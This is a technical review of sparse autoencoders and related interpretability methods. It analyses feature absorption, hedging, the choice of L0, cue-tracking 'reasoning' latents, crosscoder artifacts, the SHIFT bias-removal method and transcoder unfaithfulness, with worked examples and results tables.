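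*C²R* (2026) proves, for a model with two latents, that L1 and TopK both favour splitting and absorption over the correct decomposition when reconstruction is equally good. Both act on each input separately, so neither penalises using a "dog" latent for one dog and a composite latent for another. The paper proposes adding a penalty, computed across the inputs in a batch, that encourages each latent to fire consistently.

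Hedging has a different cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes it as mixing correlated features to make up for insufficient resources, such as too few latents. Suppose an SAE has a latent for f₁ but none for f₂, and f₂ is present, at strength 1, half the time when f₁ is present. If the latent adds only f₁, the average squared error from the missing f₂ is ½. If it adds f₁ + ½f₂, the reconstruction is always off by half of f₂, but the average squared error falls to ¼.

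The hedged latent can fire exactly when f₁ is present even though its direction is wrong, while the absorbed "dog" latent has the right direction but the wrong firing pattern. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) proves in a more general setting that recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering when it is present, or vice versa. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event a latent responds to. A high cosine similarity between a latent and a feature is therefore no evidence that the feature is absent when the latent doesn't fire.

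### What the recovery theorems assume

*On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers a model's feature directions. The paper assumes n independent, non-negative features, each zero with probability S, which the network compresses into fewer than n dimensions. The SAE has no biases and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. If it has at least n latents, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error as S approaches 1. With exactly n latents, they are the only solution.

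The proof works because, in this limit, almost every non-empty input contains a single feature, so there are no others to mix with it. This requires much more than each feature being rare. If 16,384 independent features had an average of 34 active at a time, each would be absent from 99.8% of inputs, but fewer than one input in a trillion would contain exactly one. For 95% of the non-empty inputs to contain only one, each feature would have to occur about once in 160,000 inputs. The proof also assumes independence, which rules out the hierarchies and correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

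The version with a plain ReLU encoder also requires that no two features have positive similarity. At most 4,608 directions in 2,304 dimensions can satisfy this. TopK avoids the restriction if k is well chosen.

Cui and colleagues also argue, by counterexample, that extreme sparsity is necessary. The printed example doesn't work for ReLU, because its encoder returns both active features. It can be repaired by using two features that point in opposite directions and are active at equal strength, so that they cancel and no encoder can detect either. The repaired example shows that recovery can fail without extreme sparsity, but not that it must. Their later version, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), says more cautiously that SAEs "generally fail" to recover features fully unless the features are extremely sparse.

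Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the analysis to transcoders and to cases where the encoder and decoder have separate weights. In the same limit, the loss splits into one term per feature, and a solution is optimal if and only if it reconstructs every feature correctly when that feature occurs alone. They equate this with recovering the features, but correct reconstruction doesn't imply recovery when several latents can fire at once.

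A construction in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the gap. Let v be a feature direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and give the SAE two latents:

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

The two latents sum to 2 cos θ v, so firing both at strength a/(2 cos θ) reproduces av exactly, even when cos θ = 0.1 and each latent has a similarity of only 0.1 to the feature. TopK allows this solution if k is at least 2. An L1 penalty discourages it, because the pair's activations total 10a, while a single latent along v would fire at only a. Penalizing activation size therefore gives some protection against solutions like this, even though it encourages composites.

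Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Tang and colleagues give an example of an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the first latent happens to respond more strongly to both of two features, its decoder settles on a weighted average of them. The second latent never fires, so gradient descent cannot update it. Tang and colleagues call this pattern absorption, but it is closer to merging, because one latent responds to several unrelated features. They prove that local minima of this kind exist for many groupings of features, which helps explain why researchers restart dead latents during training.

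*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports no merging in tests on synthetic data with nested features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, although theory predicted it. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but fewer than 4% of the features had a matching latent, and roughly ten times too many latents were active. Tuning the penalty helped, but even at the best of five values, an average of only 23 of 256 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.9.

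### Allowing too few active latents

In most SAE designs, the researcher chooses L0, the average number of latents active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that setting L0 below its true value makes training favor the wrong dictionary. The choice is therefore not just a matter of taste, though people often treat it as one because fewer latents are easier to read and more give better reconstruction.

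The first experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. One feature, f₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training added a component of f₀ to the latents for the other four features. These components were negative when the correlations were −0.4, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

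Negative components are probably common, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small component opposite to the Harry Potter direction. Strengthening that latent to steer a model would also push the model in this opposite direction, which may not correspond to any concept.

Their larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With its L0 set to 11, the SAE found every feature. At 18, it still found many of them. At 5, every latent was a mixture. They then compared this last SAE with one that used the correct directions but was also limited to an L0 of 5:

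| SAE with an L0 of 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixed latents | 2.73 |
| Correct directions | 4.88 |

The wrong dictionary had 44% less error than the correct one. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on that plot the correct dictionary would have the higher error at every L0 below 11.

An SAE can reduce its error by mixing features that occur together, as a two-feature example shows. Suppose f₁ occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with f₂ in another 40%, always at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents lie along f₁ and f₂, it misses one feature whenever both occur, and its expected error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent to 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length one, lowers the error to 0.154. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at f₂. If it can move too, latents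 along f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 reduce the error to zero, so the best solution still includes a latent that mixes the two features.

### Why the correct dictionary is unstable

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, shared encoder and decoder weights, and no biases. Suppose latent i fires on some inputs where feature j is present but latent j has not made the cut. Tilt latent i slightly, from fᵢ to fᵢ + εfⱼ. On those inputs, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the error changes from mⱼ² to

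(mᵢε − mⱼ)² / (1 + ε²) ≈ mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ

On all other inputs, the tilt raises the loss by only order ε². For small ε the gain is larger than this, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, and gradient descent started anywhere nearby will move away from it.

The condition holds whenever some input has more than k active features. Ordinary TopK uses the same k for every input, so a k equal to the true average number of active features would still be too low for some inputs. The experiments used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs.

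The theorem explains only part of the experimental pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the sign of the mixing follows the sign of the correlation, but mᵢ and mⱼ are both positive in the proof, so the theorem always predicts a positive component. It also predicts mixing for uncorrelated features, but the experiment found none. The results probably differ because the trained SAEs had biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents supply only departures from the average, whose sign follows the correlation.

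An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 can keep wrong features even after L0 is corrected. In one test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training and ended at the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones.

### Estimating L0 in a real model

In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that uses only the decoder, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. Two latents that each contain a share γ of the same feature are more similar by about γ², so widespread mixing should raise the average. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true L0, and it was still roughly lowest there when they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions.

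The diagnostic detects heavy mixing better than light mixing. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. A shared component of 0.2 in every latent would add 0.04, which is easy to see, but a component of 0.1 would add only 0.01, which the noise would partly hide. A low value also doesn't prove that the directions are right, since any perpendicular set scores zero, including a rotated version of the correct one.

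The experiments on Gemma-2-2b used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens, at a range of L0 values. At layer 5, similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200 and was almost flat over a wide range above that. In a separate check on more than 100 classification tasks, a few latents predicted the labels best at about the same L0. The similarity curve for Llama-3.2-1B also bent near 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, similarity was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, a design in which each latent learns its own threshold.

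Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low. Two quite different measures agree, which makes this plausible for the layers they tested but is weaker evidence that there is a single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents appeared cleaner than at 200 while others were more mixed, which suggests that the best threshold differs between latents. JumpReLU can adapt to these differences, and in the 50-feature test its L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties.

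An L0 of 200 is also well above the range in which sparse-regression theory guarantees that the active directions can be identified. For 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the coherence bound covers at most 25 active directions, and Wainwright's threshold for random directions is about 105. Readers of SAEs may therefore have to choose between a low L0, which rewards mixed directions, and a higher one, at which there would be some doubt about which latents should be active even with a perfect dictionary.

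### Changing the penalty

Chaudhry and colleagues combine the adaptive lasso's weights with the elastic net's squared penalty. Their SAE keeps a running average of each latent's activation and penalizes latents more when their average is low. The squared penalty is meant to make the correct code easier for a simple encoder to learn by limiting how fast the code can change with the model's activation.

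In the composite example, the squared term is 2 whether the input is represented by the two true directions or by the composite, so it doesn't separate them. It is only 1 when each representation supplies half of the input, so it favors solutions in which all three latents fire. The adaptive weights can exclude the composite, but only if it is rare. With the setting used for the language models, and ignoring the squared term and the limits on the weights, each feature has to occur alone about 2.8 times as often as the pair occurs together.

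Chaudhry and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of dead latents, which never fire. The table compares their design with TopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Data and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similarity 0.9, L0 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
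| Pythia-70M, L0 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, L0 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L0 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L0 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The synthetic result is striking, but the TopK baseline lacked the extra loss term that researchers normally add to revive dead latents. On the language models, the adaptive design reconstructed activations worse in every comparison, and at an L0 of 16 on Pythia it had more dead latents. More importantly, a latent can be live without matching a feature. The synthetic data came from 1,024 known directions, so the latents could have been compared with them, but the published comparison covers only dead latents and reconstruction.

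By their theorem, the method finds the right latents even without the irrepresentable condition. This result covers only the set of latents that are ever used, not which ones are active on a particular input. It depends mostly on the assumption that the running averages converge to those of an ideal encoder that already knows which latents belong. That average is zero for an unwanted latent, so the proof that the method removes unwanted latents assumes that their averages converge to zero. The stability guarantee is also loose in practice. With the squared penalty they used for the language models, it allows the code to change by up to 35 times as much as the activation.

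Cui and colleagues change the reconstruction error instead. They give less weight to entries of the activation vector that mix many features, which brings the SAE's loss closer to the error in the features themselves. They report that this makes latents easier to interpret. Reweighting cannot make the two losses equal when there are more features than dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions and, say, 16,384 features, a matrix of rank at most 2,304 would have to equal an identity matrix of rank 16,384.

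### Changing the encoder

Matching pursuit replaces an SAE's one-step encoder with a series of steps. It selects the latent with the largest projection onto the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues tested such an SAE on images of handwritten digits. They found that ordinary SAEs rely on features being nearly perpendicular, and that subtracting step by step helps extract correlated features.

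Matching pursuit does not help against composites. For the activation d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, the projection onto each true direction is 1 and the projection onto the normalized composite is √2, so matching pursuit selects the composite first and leaves no residual.

A Matryoshka SAE is trained on the sum of several reconstruction losses, each using only the first m latents, for increasing values of m. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct activations without the later ones. If "dog" is an early latent and the breeds come later, "dog" has to fire on golden retrievers too, which works against absorption.

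### Benchmarks with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test in which the true features are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The features include 10,880 arranged in 128 trees, where a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. Random correlations add further dependence between features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

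The benchmark scores the recovery of directions by matching latents to features one to one and averaging the cosine similarities. It scores the recovery of activity by treating each latent as a detector of its closest feature and computing F1 from the inputs on which the latent fires.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. None recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both feature directions and feature activity but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed well despite low scores, because it exploited the small overlaps between feature directions without learning the features. This qualifies the result of Costa and colleagues, because a more expressive encoder also has more ways to reconstruct an activation from the wrong features.

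The SAEs probably don't fail because the selection problem is impossible. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, Wainwright's threshold is about 37 active features, slightly above the benchmark's average of 34, so a lasso given the true dictionary might do reasonably well on a typical input. The SAEs, by contrast, have to learn the directions, work without most of them, and detect features with much simpler encoders.

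These features are also built to be linear and nearly perpendicular, which is the case SAEs are meant for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum test: an SAE design that fails it is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but passing is little evidence of how the design handles features that are not simple directions.

### Agreement between training runs

When the true features are unknown, researchers can train an SAE several times from different random seeds and look for latents that reappear. Three TopK runs by Chaudhry and colleagues on Pythia had explained variances between 0.759 and 0.760, but similar reconstruction scores do not show that the runs learned the same dictionary. In the construction with d₊ and d₋, replacing u with another perpendicular direction gives a second SAE that also reconstructs the feature perfectly. With cos θ = 0.1, no latent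 in one SAE has a similarity above 0.01 to any latent in the other.

The event-regime analysis traces some differences between seeds to the order in which latents form. Once one latent has explained part of the activations, the others learn from what remains, so chance differences early in training can lead to different final dictionaries.

A latent that appears in only one run is therefore doubtful as a feature of the model, but recurring in every run doesn't guarantee that a latent is correct. When L0 is too low, the data and the objective drive training away from the correct dictionary, so runs with different seeds can produce the same mixture of features, just as the lasso selects x₃ again in every new sample.

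## Latents that track a cue instead of the behaviour

Researchers work out what a latent represents from the texts that activate it. For a behaviour such as reasoning, they usually compare text that contains the behaviour with text that doesn't, and pick the latents that are much more active on the first. But written reasoning also contains words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responds only to those words would be picked too. The output to explain here is the latent's own activation, which may depend on the behaviour or on a cue that accompanies it.

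### How a latent gets its label

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed the usual procedure. They sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut them into passages of 64 tokens. For each latent they recorded the highest activation in each passage and computed

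d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / standard deviation

The 100 latents with the largest d became the candidate "reasoning features". Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. If activations are normally distributed, a d of 1 means that a random reasoning passage activates the latent more strongly than a random ordinary passage does 76% of the time.

A large d shows that the latent responds to some difference between the two collections, but that difference may have little to do with reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that separate good reasoning from bad in solutions that had earned high or low rewards during reinforcement learning. Some latents separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the solution was complete. The final answer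 was boxed in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer were enough to rank a good solution above a bad one 70% of the time.

### Why sparsity can favour the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes this problem worse. In their model, the activation on a reasoning passage is

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue such as "wait", which has strength a in every reasoning passage. The vector g stands for the reasoning itself, which varies with the problem and the wording. It is random and spreads evenly over m other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary W already contains every one of them. The code z minimises

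‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Since the directions are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks each strength towards zero separately, as the lasso does with uncorrelated variables. The shift is λ/2 because the squared error has no factor of ½ here.

Suppose the cue and the behaviour are equally strong, with a = b = 1, and that λ = 0.4 and m = 100. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 0.8², or 64%, of its energy. The behaviour has the same total energy, but its strength along any one direction is typically only 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2. The theorem says that the behaviour's expected surviving energy is at most

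b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m/(2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. Here u = 2, and the bound is 5.4%. The exact value, from a formula in the proof, is about 1.2%. The same formula shows how much depends on the number of directions:

| Directions the behaviour is spread over | Behaviour's energy kept | Cue's energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 64% |
| 10 | 32% | 64% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 64% |
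| 1,000 | almost none | 64% |

With 100 directions, only about five of the behaviour's latents are active on a given passage, and they differ from one passage to the next. The cue's latent is active every time, so it has the largest d.

This case differs from the proxies in the three-variable regression. Perpendicular directions cannot stand in for each other, so the irrepresentable condition holds easily. The behaviour disappears because its separate parts fall below the minimum signal size, and they would disappear even without the cue.

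The theorem also assumes that the behaviour has no fixed direction of its own. If half the behaviour's energy lay along one, the strength there would be 0.71, and that part would keep 51% of its energy, nearly as much as the cue. The theorem therefore describes what happens if different pieces of reasoning share no direction, and whether they share one is an empirical question.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but it needs more directions to give a useful bound. With five active latents, at most 63% of the behaviour's energy survives for 100 directions, and at most 8.6% for 1,000.

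### Adding words to ordinary text

To test the candidates, Ma and colleagues inserted the tokens that activated each latent most into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, most of which added three tokens or a couple of short phrases. They then computed d between altered and unaltered passages and kept the largest value for each latent.

They ran 22 configurations, which combined six models with different layers, two collections of reasoning texts and three ways of ranking latents. In the 14 main configurations, the added tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by a d of at least 0.2, and the range was 43% to 96% over all 22. But a d of 0.2 is a small effect, and the share of latents with a large one varies much more between models. The table gives results for the mathematical reasoning texts.

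| Model and layer | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 90% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 45% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 83% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 46% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 56% | 2% |

A few words are enough to strongly activate most of the candidate latents in Gemma-3-4B, but these words explain little of what the candidates respond to in the two Gemma 2 models.

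The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity either. Picking the internal variables that differ most between two collections of text would favour cues whether the variables were sparse or dense. Testing the theorem's mechanism would require repeating the experiment on SAEs that differ only in sparsity.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some latents did not respond to added tokens. For these, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what the latent detects and then write two kinds of test:

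- text without reasoning that should activate the latent, which counted if the activation was more than half the latent's maximum on the reasoning samples
- paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it, which counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum

The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. Gemini then classified each latent using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the others, as genuine reasoning features.

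One latent seems to detect a style of writing. It was active on passages such as "First, I should consider the importance of consistency". Gemini found that it also fired on a description of stocking a break room with coffee, as long as the text used words like "first", "next" and "effectively". It did not fire on a subtraction problem about stickers paraphrased without the first-person narration.

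### What a defender could reply

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions, and call the definition intentionally strict. The feature must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, not respond to text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

A defender could object that some of the counterexamples do contain reasoning. One supposedly non-reasoning text explains that hikers crossing a mountain pass must first navigate a ridge and then traverse a glacier. That is a plan, so a latent for planning should fire on it. Some of the paraphrases also replace someone working through a problem with a summary of the solution. The summary keeps the numbers but leaves out the decisions about what to do next, which may be what the latent represents.

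Reasoning may also be too broad a category to have its own latent. Deduction, arithmetic and changing one's mind could each have one instead. And because of absorption, a latent with the right direction may fail to fire on a paraphrase that activates a more specific latent.

The search is also demanding, with up to 50 attempts to activate a latent and 50 to avoid activating it. Running it on latents with undisputed meanings, such as one for a particular language, would show how many good latents it rejects.

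These objections weaken the conclusion that none of the latents represents any kind of reasoning. But they don't support the original labels, which a large d did not justify. Ma and colleagues themselves leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that one latent responds to both a cue and the reasoning.

The best evidence for the defence comes from a different kind of SAE. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. They looked for latents for five relations, including planning and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). After they removed cue words such as "wait" from held-out passages, the best backtracking latent still detected 66% of the passages. The latents from two ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, detected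 under 5%.

This result supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion about ordinary SAEs, but it also shows that a sparse dictionary can contain a latent that detects backtracking without the obvious cues. Averaging cancels much of what varies from token to token and preserves what is constant across the passage, so backtracking seems to have a stable component. That component could still be a subtler cue that the rewriting didn't remove. The test also measures only detection, so it doesn't show that Qwen uses the latent's direction when it backtracks.

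Ma and colleagues ran one small test of whether Gemma-3-12B uses the candidate latents. They strengthened each of three latents and measured the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Latent strengthened | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

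The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is wrong for latents 1053 and 0. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The intervention added twice the latent's maximum activation at every step, which could disrupt the model whatever the latent represents. Removing the latents while the model solves problems would better test whether it needs them.

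### Latents that seem to belong to one model

An L1 penalty can also make a latent look specific to one model when two models share it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one per model. If the base direction has length zero and the chat direction doesn't, the latent looks like something the model learned in chat training.

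Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the L1 penalty can produce this pattern by itself. For each latent, the penalty is λ times

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

**Complete shrinkage** occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, f is 1 and λ is 0.4. As with the cue and the behaviour, the penalty subtracts up to 0.2 from each. The chat direction gets length 0.8 and the base direction 0, so the latent appears exclusive to the chat model.

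**Latent decoupling** occurs when other latents represent a chat-only latent's concept in the base model. For a concept of strength 1 in both models, one shared latent adds 2λ to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction add λ each, so the total penalty is the same. Both solutions also reconstruct the two models equally well, so L1 doesn't favour either. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it takes up only one of the limited number of active latents, while the pair takes up two.

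To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations h_base:

minimise Σ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

They divide this β by the value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To separate the two causes, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the part it failed to reconstruct. The concept is in the unreconstructed part after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling.

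Both kinds of crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active latents each. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed the test. Some had a base-only partner pointing in exactly the same direction. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the latents matter to the chat model's output. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the original chat model's. They used the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that ranked most chat-specific by decoder length. For BatchTopK, the top half of these closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the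 bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by the β ratios instead identified a half that came close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but decoder length was a poor way to find them.

About 40% of the chat-specific latents also respond to a cue, firing mainly on the special tokens that mark where a conversational turn begins or ends. Here the cue is part of how the model works. Copying the chat model's activations on those tokens alone, and using the base model's everywhere else, brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as the best half of the latents did. A latent that responds to a particular token is misleading only if it is labelled as tracking something else.

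BatchTopK crosscoders miss some differences between two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten models fine-tuned to have specific behaviours. BatchTopK crosscoders found a relevant latent in four or five of them, depending on the sparsity setting, while a new design that focuses on differences in activation found one in all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model and fixes their direction for the other model at zero. This removes the pressure to share those latents, but the zero is then a design choice, not evidence that the other model lacks the concept, so a test like the β ratio is still necessary.

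### Removing latents that a person judges irrelevant

Latents can be useful even if they don't match a model's features exactly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used them to stop a classifier from using gender as a proxy for profession. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession predicted the labels equally well, so the labels couldn't show which one the classifier should use.

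Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including many related to gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

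| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Zeroing the latents changed the classifier's predictions, which is strong evidence that the classifier used them. The result also shows that the latents separated gender from profession well enough for a person to tell them apart, which individual neurons did not. Sparsity made the list of latents short enough to read, and the person supplied the information missing from the training data.

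Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two larger models. Each entry below gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The concept bottleneck, an alternative method, classifies a biography only by how closely it matches a set of concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6%, 4.1% | 70.8%, 23.4% |
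| SHIFT | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1%, 86.8% | 94.7%, 91.5% |

Without retraining, SHIFT worked much less well than it had on Pythia. It still removed gender, since the predictions matched gender only 52% to 53% of the time. The remaining errors probably occurred because the classifier's old weights no longer suited the altered activations, which would explain why retraining helped so much. With retraining, the original result holds up, although the concept bottleneck does about as well on the larger model.

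Others have turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a classifier trained to predict the unwanted label, and removes the latents that contribute most to that prediction. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also chooses latents automatically, by how much they affect the accuracy of gender predictions. These versions need labels for the proxy, whereas the original method needed only a person who could recognise it.

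The benchmark collection *SAEBench* (2025) defines the score as

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For SHIFT on Pythia without retraining, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the automatic score on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. With the standard ten latents removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, the score correlated at −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted feature with a single latent, so removing the other nine or 499 can only do damage.

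Chanin's result means that an SAE can be good at removing a bias without having learned the right features. The result doesn't undermine the original experiment, in which a person decided which latents to remove and how many.

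## Sparse replacements and pruned circuits that compute something else

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, while the original weights still do the computation. Other methods replace part of the network with a sparse imitation, or delete most of the network and study what remains. The resulting network can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. In this section, the output to explain is the original model's, and its true dependencies are the internal steps the model relies on to produce it.

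### From describing a layer to replacing it

Transformers alternate attention with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. An MLP reads a token's vector x, computes the activations of thousands of neurons from it, and adds a weighted sum of their outputs back to the vector. A transcoder is a sparse imitation of this step. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied, it is a wide network with one layer of ReLU neurons, the latents, and training minimises

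‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where T(x) is the transcoder's output and z contains the activations of its latents.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. SAE latents before an MLP affect those after it through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one latent on another changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons. If attention stays fixed, an earlier latent then contributes its activation times a fixed weight to a later one, and researchers can draw these contributions as a graph.

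Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's latents describe what the activations contain, so a poor choice of latents makes the description hard to use but doesn't misstate how the model computes. A transcoder can be accurate and easy to read but compute its outputs by a different method from the model's, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. It may then give different outputs from the model on unfamiliar inputs. Transcoders have less freedom than the sorting comparison suggests, because they have to match the original model after every layer. Two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be running the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still differ from the original within a layer.

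### A latent that memorises one input

Olah's example is a layer that computes absolute values, which takes two ReLU neurons for each entry of the input:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an extra latent that adds

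p · ReLU(s p·x − b)

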